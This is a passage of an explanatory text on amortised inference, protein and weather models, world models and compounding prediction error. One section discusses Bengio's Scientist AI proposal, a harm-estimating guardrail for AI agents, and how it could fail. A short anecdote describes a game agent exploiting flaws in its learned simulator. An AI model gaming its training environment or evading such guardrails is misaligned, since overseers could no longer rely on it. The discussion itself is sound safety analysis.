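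The trained network takes a complete table as input, and its weights stay fixed. Conventional methods have to train from scratch on every table. One example is gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

The first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, describes a version that handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. The company reports these results, among others:

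| Benchmark | Rank of the best TabPFN-3.5 version | Share of tests won against the best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| TabArena (standard tables) | 1 of 89 | 96% |
| BeyondArena (more varied and difficult tables) | 1 of 29 | 79% |
| STRABLE (tables containing text) | 1 of 197 | 98% |
| TALENT (300 datasets) | 1 of 37 | 91% |

The developer, Prior Labs, ran these comparisons itself, and the first three ranks belong to a variant that uses extra computation for each prediction. Despite the overall ranks, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still scored higher on BeyondArena tests that, like real forecasting, train a method on earlier rows and check it on later ones. These networks also scored higher on tables from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs attributes part of the gap to table size, since TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods in both categories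 on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

Results on medical data are also mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, did better than the boosted-tree program XGBoost on diabetes and heart-disease data, but XGBoost did better on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759).

### One network for many models

TabPFN's prior is built in, so a user who knows how the data arose cannot simply supply that information as input. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) presents a network that takes a statistical model as input along with the data. The input is a list with one entry for the prior and one for each observation. Each entry contains a distribution type and its numerical parameters.

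The design generalises a simple rule for Gaussian distributions. Suppose an unknown quantity has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and precision 1, where precision is one divided by the variance. A measurement then gives the value 4 with precision 3. The posterior precision is 1 + 3 = 4, and the posterior mean is (1 × 0 + 3 × 4)/4 = 3. Each entry on the list contributes separately, and the contributions can be added in any order. Most other distributions have no such exact rule, so Ko and Domke's network learns a numerical summary of each entry, adjusts the summaries in light of one another, adds them, and converts the total into a Gaussian posterior. Removing the adjustment step increased the error in the posterior mean fivefold.

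Training one network on problems with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations took less than 24 hours on one GPU. The trained network then computes a posterior in about 15 milliseconds. Supporting another type of observation requires training a small extra module for about five hours.

A single pass is usually less accurate than a method that spends longer on the particular case. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) call the difference between the network's answer and the best answer within the same family of distributions the *amortisation gap*. They try to close it with a network that revises its answer several times. Ko and Domke's network has a further source of error, because no Gaussian can match a posterior with two separate peaks.

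*Importance sampling* can reduce both errors. It draws many values from the network's distribution and weights each one by the prior times the *likelihood* (the probability of the observed data given that value), divided by the network's probability for that value. Suppose the true posterior is 90% for cause A and 10% for cause B, but the network outputs 60% and 40%. Out of 1,000 draws, about 600 are A and 400 are B. The weights for A and B are in the ratio of 0.9/0.6 to 0.1/0.4, or 1.5 to 0.25, so the weighted totals are in the ratio of about 900 to 100, which matches the true posterior. This correction fails if the network gives B zero probability, because B is then never drawn.

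Ko and Domke compared the results with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a widely used form of MCMC. The table below covers problems larger than any in training. The errors are distances from a reference posterior computed with much longer NUTS runs.

| Test problems | Network alone | Network with importance sampling | NUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| More unknowns | 0.031 in 0.02 s | 0.024 in 0.24 s | 0.012 in 308 s |
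| More observations | 0.027 in 0.02 s | 0.0013 in under 0.5 s | 0.0025 in 95 s |
| More of both | 0.040 in 0.10 s | 0.0039 in 0.45 s | 0.0052 in 157 s |

With more observations, importance sampling reduced the error by a factor of about 20. With more unknowns, it reduced the error by less than a quarter, and NUTS was twice as accurate. Given enough time, NUTS was also more accurate on problems within the training range that had very little data or several types of observation. On 12 real datasets, the network with importance sampling had the lowest error at the largest budgets tested and took 2 to 10 seconds per dataset.

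The network was timed on a GPU and NUTS on one processor core, which had been faster for NUTS in preliminary tests. If the times in the table are taken at face value, the time saved makes up for a 24-hour training run after roughly 280 to 910 problems.

### Protein shapes without simulated motion

The saving is very large for proteins. *Molecular dynamics* simulates a protein by repeatedly calculating the forces on its atoms and moving them a tiny distance. Each step covers about two millionths of a nanosecond. Many important changes of shape take at least a millisecond, which requires about 500 billion steps.

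BioEmu, a system from Microsoft Research, generates random shapes of a protein from its amino-acid sequence, without simulating the protein's motion. It is designed to produce each shape as often as it occurs in a real sample of the protein. Sarah Lewis, Frank Noé and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2025. They trained it on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion in total, along with known protein structures and laboratory measurements of stability. On one GPU, it generates thousands of independent shapes per hour.

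BioEmu's reported error in predicting differences in free energy is about 1 kilocalorie per mole. The difference in free energy between two shapes determines the ratio in which they occur, and at room temperature an error of that size changes the ratio by a factor of about five. For a protein that is folded 95% of the time, the prediction might be anywhere from 78% to 99%. That is accurate enough to separate stable proteins from unstable ones, but not to detect small effects. BioEmu also generates shapes in no particular order, so they don't show how long a protein takes to change from one to another.

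AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, discards even more. It predicts a protein's folded structure from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins, but it does not predict the steps by which the protein folds. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. In 2022, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether the intermediate stages of AlphaFold 2 and similar programs matched real folding pathways. The programs did worse than a trivial rule based on features such as the length of the protein.

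AlphaFold shows that predicting an outcome accurately doesn't require predicting the events that lead to it. But a planner who wants to intervene in those events does need to predict them. For example, someone who wants to stop a protein from misfolding needs to know about the intermediate stages of folding.

### Data unlike the training data

The coin network can give wrong answers when the number of tosses changes. Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times, gets 14 heads, and enters 14 into the network trained on ten tosses. If the network extends the formula it learned, it outputs 15/12, or a 125% chance of heads. The correct answer is 15/22, or 68%. A different network might output something else, because training does not constrain its output for inputs above ten. A wrong but plausible answer would be harder to notice than an impossible one.

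Ko and Domke's network became overconfident in this way. Its 90% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time in tests with up to 400 observations, but only 57% of the time in tests with up to 1,024.

A network may also appear accurate because of its prior. In *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, Huang, Lee and He (2026) estimated the risk of dementia in one group of patients by borrowing data from an earlier group whose risk was much higher. On a logarithmic scale, the network's estimate was −1.60 and the observed value was −1.58. The researchers conclude that the network recovered the risk in the later group, though they do not claim greater precision. However, they had trained it with a uniform prior from −3 to 0, which has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The network's posterior had a standard deviation of 0.86, so it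 had learned almost nothing from the patients, and its estimate was accurate mainly because the prior mean was already close to the observed value.

Their simulations give better evidence for the method. When outcomes differed between two otherwise similar groups, a case included in the training simulations, the network's bias was about 0.15, compared with at least 0.66 for three standard methods. When the groups were alike, the standard methods were often better.

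One repair uses real data in training even though nobody knows the true causes behind them. Bayes' rule implies that

prior × likelihood ÷ posterior = probability of the data

The right-hand side does not depend on θ, so the left-hand side must have the same value for every θ. With seven heads in ten tosses and a uniform prior, the left-hand side is 0.117 ÷ 1.289 at θ = 0.5 and 0.267 ÷ 2.935 at θ = 0.7. Both are 1/11. If the left-hand side varies with θ when calculated using a network's posterior, that posterior must be wrong. A *self-consistency loss* penalises this variation.

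Kucharský and colleagues tested such a loss on a problem with 20 unknown averages. The ordinary training data came from averages near 0, and the additional data, which were not labeled with their causes, came from averages of 5. For new data with averages of 5, the network's estimates of the probability of the data became almost perfect. A small error remained when the averages were 8, which is further from 0 than in any of the training data. These results required an exact formula for the likelihood, and the benefits were inconsistent when another network had to approximate it.

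Self-consistency makes a network better at computing the posterior for a given model. If that model is wrong about the world, even the exact posterior will be misleading, so MCMC would have the same problem.

More training is also very unlikely to remove the worst-case difficulty that Dagum and Luby proved, so amortised inference can work only if the cases people care about are easier than the worst ones.

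### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose using amortised inference to make advanced AI safer. Their system, called Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Its inference machine would estimate the probability of one thing given another, taking all the theories into account.

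Averaging over every theory for every question would require too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the answers. For difficult questions, the network could use extra computation to generate explanations that improve its estimate. They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

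Bengio and colleagues emphasise that the answers would converge to the correct probabilities as computing power increased. This is an advantage over a method whose errors need not shrink, but it does not establish how large the error could be with the computing power available. Ko and Domke could measure their network's errors because NUTS can solve problems with 32 unknowns, but no comparable reference exists for theories about the whole world.

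Rare harms are particularly difficult to learn. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and the network puts the chance at one in a hundred million. Averaged over such questions, this mistake adds only about 0.000004 to the logarithmic loss, so ordinary training would hardly correct it. Developers could train more heavily on dangerous cases, but they would have to know what those cases look like. A guardrail matters most for actions that nobody has tried before, which are also the most likely to fall outside the training data.

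Another objection is that people could turn a system without goals into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve an aim and carry out each answer. Safety would then depend on how people used the system as well as on how it worked.

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not report tests of a complete system.

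## Learned models of how the world changes

A planner needs a prediction for every action it considers. Sparse sampling gets these predictions from a simulator, and a programmer can write one for chess because the rules are short. Nobody can write out the rules of a kitchen or a busy junction, so researchers train networks to predict what happens there. A *world model* is a learned predictor of the next state, given the present state and an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as

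p(next state, next observation, reward | present state, action)

Suppose a glass is standing at the edge of a table. A hand-written simulator computes what the glass will do from equations a programmer wrote. A video generator that doesn't take actions as input continues the scene plausibly, so the glass may fall or stay where it is. A world model predicts one outcome if a robot pushes the glass and another if the robot pulls it back. A policy outputs "pull it back" without predicting the outcome. Only the simulator and the world model let a planner compare actions by their predicted outcomes.

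Researchers use the term "world model" more loosely than this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It also warns that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for choosing actions.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. Around 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna program learned a model from experience and used it for extra practice between real actions. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the term "world model" in 2018 with an agent that practised a video game inside a neural network's imitation of it. At first the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, which didn't work in the real game. Making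 the imitation more random largely solved the problem.

### The parts and the training losses

DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, has the usual structure. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its main parts:

- An *encoder* compresses each image into a latent state, which is a short list of discrete symbols.
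- A *dynamics model* keeps a running memory of past latent states and actions, and predicts the next latent state before the next image arrives.
- Small networks predict the reward and whether the game will continue.
- A *decoder* reconstructs the image from the latent state.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

total loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual image, reward or continuation. The dynamics and representation losses both measure the KL divergence between the latent state that the encoder produces after receiving the image and the one that the dynamics model predicts without it. The dynamics loss trains the dynamics model to match the encoder's state, while the representation loss trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict.

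An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state. The prediction loss discourages this because the decoder could not reconstruct different images from the same state. Hafner and colleagues also switch off the other two losses whenever the divergence is below a small threshold.

The agent then learns to act from imagined rollouts of 16 steps, which the dynamics model generates in latent states without drawing images. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value of everything after the last imagined step. This matters because with Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away still has 5% of its full weight. A third network, the *actor*, learns which actions lead to high total reward. During play the actor chooses actions directly, without looking ahead, so Dreamer amortises planning as other networks amortise inference.

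### What should the model predict?

Dreamer learns to predict the full observation. This gives the network much more to learn from than rewards alone, since a 640 × 360 image has 230,400 pixels and a reward is a single number that is usually zero. When Hafner and colleagues removed different training signals on 14 tasks, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and much less on predicting rewards and values. However, the network also uses capacity to predict irrelevant details such as clouds and wallpaper.

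Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting every pixel is a mistake. His *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) encodes the present and the future separately, and predicts the encoded future from the encoded present. It has no decoder, so the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. But without a decoder, the encoder could again give everything the same code, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. To guard against this, Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts the output of a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first.

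Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in 2025 on more than a million hours of video with parts hidden. They then trained a version that takes a robot arm's movements as input, using 62 hours of robot recordings. The robot receives a photograph of the goal, tries many sequences of movements in the model, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal in the model's encoding. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories in 65% to 80% of attempts. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video. But the researchers had to supply photographs of intermediate stages, so people did part of the long-range planning.

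*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* accepts that pixel-perfect output is the wrong goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to check what an encoder has lost. If a glass appears in the input image but not in the decoded one, the latent state no longer contains the glass. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has since released a hierarchical version of JEPA.

DeepMind's MuZero leaves out the most detail about its environment. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it converts the board or screen into a hidden state and predicts only the quantities its search uses: the reward, the value and the likely best move. Its training doesn't require the hidden state to resemble a board, so the agent can learn whatever internal rules give the most accurate plans. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level and set a new record on a collection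 of Atari games. DreamerV3 later did better on Atari with much less computation, so predicting only what matters for value is not always more efficient.

### Planning well with a false model

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a precise definition of a model that is good enough for planning. A *Bellman update* takes a policy π and a guess v at the value of each state, and improves the guess by looking one step ahead:

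new v(s) = average over π's actions a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) }

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy with a value function, even if they differ in every other way.

The workshop with one machine shows how large the disagreement can be. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to run a good machine and service a worn one, and the values of a good, worn and broken machine are 87.6, 73.9 and 48.9. In a false model of the same workshop, running a good machine never wears it out but sometimes breaks it immediately.

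| After running a good machine for one step | True process | False model |
|---|---|---|
| Still good | 90% | 96.45% |
| Worn | 10% | 0% |
| Broken | 0% | 3.55% |
| Average value of the next state | 86.2 | 86.2 |

The rest of the false model is correct. The averages in the last row are equal, so both models give the same values and the same best policy, and an owner who plans with the false model makes no mistakes.

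An owner who uses the false model to order spare parts does make a mistake. If each step is a day, the model predicts about a dozen breakdowns a year. In reality the machine never breaks under the best policy, because the owner services it as soon as it is worn.

The equivalence also fails when the values change. If repairing a broken machine costs 60 instead of 30, the true value of a good machine is still 87.6, because repairs never happen, but its value under the false model is 78.3. An owner who trusted that figure would accept an offer of 80 for the business, which is less than it is worth.

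Grimm shows that the set of equivalent models shrinks as more policies and value functions are included. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) restates the limiting case, in which only the true model is equivalent for all policies and value functions. The designer therefore has to know in advance what the model will be used for. But a model that leaves things out can make better use of a small network, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models trained this way can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity.

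MuZero seems to have this drawback in practice. In 2023, Jinke He and colleagues tested how well its model could evaluate policies that differed from the ones it had trained on, and found that it did so poorly. The model is therefore least reliable when a planner considers an unusual course of action, which limits how much planning with the model can improve on what the agent already does.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

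Finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft is a common test of long-horizon planning. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to gather materials and make a series of tools, each needed for the next. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time, using a setting that made blocks easier to break. Finding a diamond at some point during training is much easier than finding one in every game, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally.

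Its successor, Dreamer 4, practised only inside a learned model, never in the game itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained this two-billion-parameter model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games. An agent built on Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model, learned by imitating the same recordings.

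| Result | Dreamer 4 | Agent built on Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Made an iron pickaxe | 29% | 11% |
| Found a diamond | 0.7% | 0% |

The iron pickaxe is the stronger result, because 0.7% is only about seven games. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe, an earlier tool, in over 90% of games. Practising in the model gave a larger gain over imitation alone for harder items.

The researchers also tested Dreamer 4's model separately from the agent by asking a person to play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier model, the player completed five, partly because when the player placed a few blocks, that model added large structures nobody had built. Dreamer 4 predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes turn into other items.

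Most video has no record of the actions behind it, but a world model may need that record for only part of its training data. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on all their video of a game but gave it only 100 hours of the recorded actions. On one measure of image quality, the model achieved 85% of the improvement that the full set of actions gave, and on another, all of it. When they withheld every action from two regions of the game that look quite unlike the rest, the figures were 76% and 80%. Designers might similarly be able to teach a robot most of what it needs from ordinary video.

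### Genie

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a world from a written description and let the user move around in it. They use no game engine, as Google's *Ask a Techspert* points out, so the network has to predict every reflection and collision itself. The latest version, Genie 4, came out as a research preview on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that it adds sound, more natural human movement and better physics, and lets users change the scene by typing while it runs.

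A scene in Genie 4 stays consistent for up to two minutes, which the newspaper describes as double the previous limit. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the earlier announcement, had claimed consistency for "a few minutes". Mint found that Google's public version ran for at most 60 seconds before the simulation began to degrade. An experienced player needs ten times as long as Genie 4's two minutes to find a diamond.

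Appearance is also a poor guide to whether a robot could plan with such a model. Mint gives the example of a broken freezer at the back of a shop. No camera has recorded it, so nobody could predict from video of the aisles that the fish will rot. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* acknowledges that Genie 3 could not reproduce real places exactly. In a research experiment with Genie 4, the language model Gemini 4 Argon split robot tasks into steps and Genie simulated them. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* adds that details can still drift in longer simulations.

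Comparing Genie with its competitors is difficult because the field has no agreed test. Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026) describes a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence survey of 102 public benchmarks for robots, self-driving cars and world models. The academy found the benchmarks fragmented, and some of their creators were also competing on them.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting provides far better evidence. A learned weather model does not take actions as input, so it is only the predictive half of a world model. But every forecast can be checked within days, and the models can be compared with physics simulations that have improved for decades. The most accurate of these simulations come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

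Google DeepMind trained the two best-known learned weather models, GraphCast and GenCast, on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Remi Lam and colleagues described GraphCast in *Science* in 2023, and Ilan Price and colleagues described GenCast in *Nature* in 2024.

| | GraphCast | GenCast |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 1979–2017 | 1979–2018 |
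| Time covered by one step | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Length of forecast | 10 days | 15 days |
| Output | One forecast | A random sample of possible forecasts |
| Time per forecast on one AI chip | Under 1 minute | About 8 minutes |
| Physics simulation for comparison | HRES, a single forecast | ENS, a set of about 50 forecasts |
| Share of targets on which it was better | 90% of 1,380 | 97.2% of 1,320 |

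A target combines a quantity, an altitude and a time ahead, such as the temperature at five kilometres three days from now. The simulations take hours on a supercomputer. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips.

GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours ago, and takes 40 of these steps to make a ten-day forecast. It was trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting a town, with winds of 30 metres per second if it hits and 10 if it misses. Forecasting 20 gives an expected squared error of 100, while forecasting 10 or 30 gives 200, so the forecast with the lowest expected error is a wind speed that will not occur. GenCast avoids this averaging by refining random noise into one definite forecast. Repeating the process with different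 noise gives a set of forecasts, and the storm would hit the town in about half of them.

Weather services now use such models every day. The European Centre began running its own, AIFS, in February 2025 and in July added a version that produces many forecasts. In December 2025 the American weather agency, NOAA, introduced a model based on GraphCast that needs 0.3% of the computation of the agency's physics simulation. Both services kept their simulations. Learned models can replace the computationally heavy step of forecasting, but the services still need physics to work out the present state of the atmosphere from scattered measurements. ERA5 itself was made by combining old measurements with a physics model.

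The accuracy of learned weather models on extreme weather depends on whether their training data contained anything similar. GenCast predicted extreme heat, cold and wind better than ENS did. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all hurricanes of categories 3 to 5 from the training set of another model, FourCastNet. The retrained model could not predict category 5 storms and consistently underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still predict them there because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues (2025) compared several learned models with HRES on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. HRES was more accurate, and the learned models tended to predict values too close to the old records.

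Record-breaking events are too rare to change an average score much, but they are the events for which forecast errors are most dangerous. That is a strong reason for forecasting services to keep their simulations.

### Language models as simulators

An agent that shops online or does office work interacts with its environment through text, and a language model can act as the world model there. After each action, the model predicts the environment's next message, such as "the drawer is open and contains a key". Researchers from the Southern University of Science and Technology, Microsoft Research and elsewhere tested this in five text environments, as reported in The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*.

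Given only three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77% of next states correctly in a simulated household. After training on recorded interactions, two much smaller models predicted over 99% correctly in the household and about 98.6% in a simulated laboratory, but only about 70% on a set of text adventure puzzles.

The team also checked whether plans made in the simulated environment worked in the real one. In the structured environments, these plans succeeded over 90% as often as plans made by direct interaction. In WebShop, an imitation shopping site, the figure averaged about 70% and was much lower for weaker agents. It rose to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real observations of the site.

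That last result suggests that the main problem was missing facts. Opening a drawer has nearly the same effect in every household, but no rule determines which red shoes a shop has in stock. More data helped in both kinds of environment. Accuracy in the structured ones stopped improving at around 20,000 recorded attempts, while accuracy in the shop was still improving at 70,000.

A model could achieve high accuracy by predicting what usually happens next, even if its predictions don't depend on the actions in the right way. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing the planned actions and comparing the changes in the predictions with the changes in the real outcomes. Only their model, which lists the effect of each action in turn, showed a statistically significant relationship between the two. For the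 other models, the relationship was absent or went in the wrong direction, so a planner could not use them to choose between actions.

### Rules or surface patterns

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a large language model learns a world model just from training on text. The best-known evidence comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the colour of each piece from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

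Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions how much this shows. In her 2025 essay *LLMs and World Models*, she points out that people use the term "world model" in different senses and that the evidence for such models inside language models is mixed. The Othello network's information about the board could come from a compact set of rules or from many narrow rules of thumb that each cover a few positions. Later analysis of the network found many narrow rules. Either kind of rule would predict ordinary games well, but the narrow rules may fail in a position that none of them covers.

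Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a failure of this kind in 2024. They trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it gave valid routes almost every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, including some that passed over other streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets and the network had to find detours, its accuracy fell to 67%. In 2025 they trained another network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they trained it further to predict forces, it appeared to use a law that was not Newton's and that differed from one group of solar systems to another.

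Learned weather models fall between these cases. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather with disturbances that never occur in nature, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics. The simulated atmosphere responded much as physical theory predicts, which would be surprising if the model had only memorised typical weather. Yet FourCastNet could not predict from weaker hurricanes how strong a hurricane can become. Evidently, a network can learn the rules well enough to predict new combinations of familiar conditions and still fail to predict conditions more extreme than any in its data.

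## How prediction errors grow, and predicting many steps at once

A model that is accurate one step ahead can be useless a hundred steps ahead, because a rollout uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Researchers call the resulting growth in error *compounding error*, and its rate limits how far ahead a planner can usefully look. GraphCast repeats its step 40 times in a ten-day forecast, and a robot that makes ten predictions per second of movement needs 600 to plan one minute.

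### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* limits how much error can build up. It assumes that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any event about the next state is within ε of the true probability. To prove the lemma, we run the model and the real process side by side from the same state.

1. It is possible to link the random draws of the two processes so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε.
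2. As long as they are in the same state, they have at most an ε chance of parting at the next step. The chance that they part at some point in the first t steps is therefore at most tε.
3. The two processes can disagree about an event only if they have parted. The model's probability for any event after t steps is therefore off by at most tε.
4. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward after t steps is also off by at most tε. Over H steps, these errors add up to at most ε(1 + 2 + … + H), or about εH²/2.

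With ε = 0.001, the limits are:

| Horizon H | Error in a probability at the last step | Error in total reward | Greatest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |

Making the horizon ten times as long raises the bound on the error in total reward a hundredfold. The table's bound of 1 is uninformative, since no probability can be off by more than 1. Using the exact chance of parting, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, lowers the bounds for 1,000 steps to 0.63 for the error in probability and 368 for the error in total reward, which are still too large for most purposes. For the lemma to guarantee an error in total reward within 1% of the maximum over 1,000 steps, ε must be at most 0.00002.

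As with state abstraction, a planner can lose up to twice this error. Discounting limits the total error to εγ/(1 − γ)², which has the same squared factor as the bounds on merging states. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this limit is about 10 out of a possible 100.

### When errors grow faster or slower

The lemma assumes that the error bound ε holds in every state, but developers usually measure a model's average error on recorded data. A rollout can drift into states unlike any in the recordings, where the error per step may be far larger. The total error can then grow much faster than developers would expect from the measured average.

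The lemma also treats a near miss as a complete miss. If a model predicts that a ball will stop one millimetre from where it does stop, its probability for the exact position is off by 1, and the lemma guarantees nothing. Measuring the error as a distance is more informative here. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, give the corresponding bound for processes without randomness:

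error after K steps ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

Here ε is the largest one-step error, measured as a distance, and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states.

| L | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5ε | 10ε |
| 1 | 10ε | 100ε |
| 1.1 | 16ε | about 138,000ε |

Small differences in position shrink as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, so earlier prediction errors fade. Differences grow when a robot's hand brushes the edge of a cup, because a millimetre can determine whether the cup falls over. In chaotic systems, small differences grow exponentially.

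Errors can also cancel. If the errors at each step are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their typical total after 100 steps is ten times the error of one step, rather than a hundred. Some actions remove errors. In the workshop from the first section, servicing returns the machine to good condition from any state, so a wrong prediction about wear stops mattering after the next service.

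### Short rollouts and replanning

One remedy is to keep rollouts short. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues trained agents on rollouts of a few steps, each starting from a state the agent had visited in the real environment. A thousand simulated steps might then be split into 200 rollouts of five steps each. With ε = 0.001, the probability of any event within one of these rollouts would be off by at most 0.005.

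A five-step rollout predicts nothing past the fifth step, so a value function has to estimate the rest. Dreamer combines its 16-step rollouts with a critic for the same reason. Errors in the value function directly affect the choice of action. The method also works less well if the improved agent visits states that are missing from the recordings.

Another remedy is *model predictive control*, in which the planner makes a plan, carries out the first action or two, observes the result, and plans again from there. Suppose a robot's hand moves one millimetre further than predicted at each of 100 steps. The hand ends up ten centimetres off if the robot follows its original plan without observing its position, but if the robot observes and replans after every step, the gap between the hand's predicted and actual position never exceeds a millimetre.

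Replanning doesn't help a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose the workshop owner replans every day with a perfect model but looks only three days ahead. She runs the worn machine each time, because that looks better over three days. Once it breaks, she never repairs it, because a repair costs 30 and the next two days would bring in less than 20. To choose the first action well, a planner still has to predict far enough to include the consequences that matter. Replanning also requires a new search at every step, and it cannot undo a mistake such as dropping a glass.

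### Predicting the endpoint directly

Li and Xia's team use a model that takes the present state and the complete list of planned actions, compresses the list into a single code, and predicts the final state in one pass. Its errors cannot compound because it never feeds predictions back in, but the effect of a long list of actions is harder to learn than the effect of one action. Tests are therefore needed to show whether direct prediction is more accurate than predicting step by step.

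The researchers compared it with MoSim, a model that predicts step by step and has built-in knowledge of physics. The table gives mean squared errors for simulated robots controlled mostly by an expert policy.

| Robot | Steps ahead | Direct prediction | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Hopper | 100 | 0.27 | 30.3 |
| Cheetah | 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 0.45 | 11.0 |
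| Humanoid | 1 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Humanoid | 100 | 5.8 | 17.5 |

For the hopper, MoSim was more accurate than direct prediction one step ahead, but its error at 100 steps was more than 100 times as large. One-step accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a model for long-range use. Direct prediction's advantage was smaller when the robots moved at random, and MoSim predicted the cheetah better 200 steps ahead, with an error of 0.32 compared with 0.51. Direct prediction was trained on distances of up to 100 steps, and it becomes less accurate beyond them. Its error for the expert-controlled hopper increased tenfold between 100 and 200 steps.

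Li and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the training objective. With L = 1.1, an error in the first of 100 steps can grow about 12,500-fold by the end, while an error in the last step does not grow. One-step training weights both errors equally, but training on the endpoint gives more weight to the steps that affect it most. When the researchers retrained an older kind of model on distant endpoints, its long-range predictions also improved significantly.

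A planner given only the predicted endpoint can't check whether the robot would hit something on the way. It still has to choose which possible action lists to evaluate.

### Temporal abstraction

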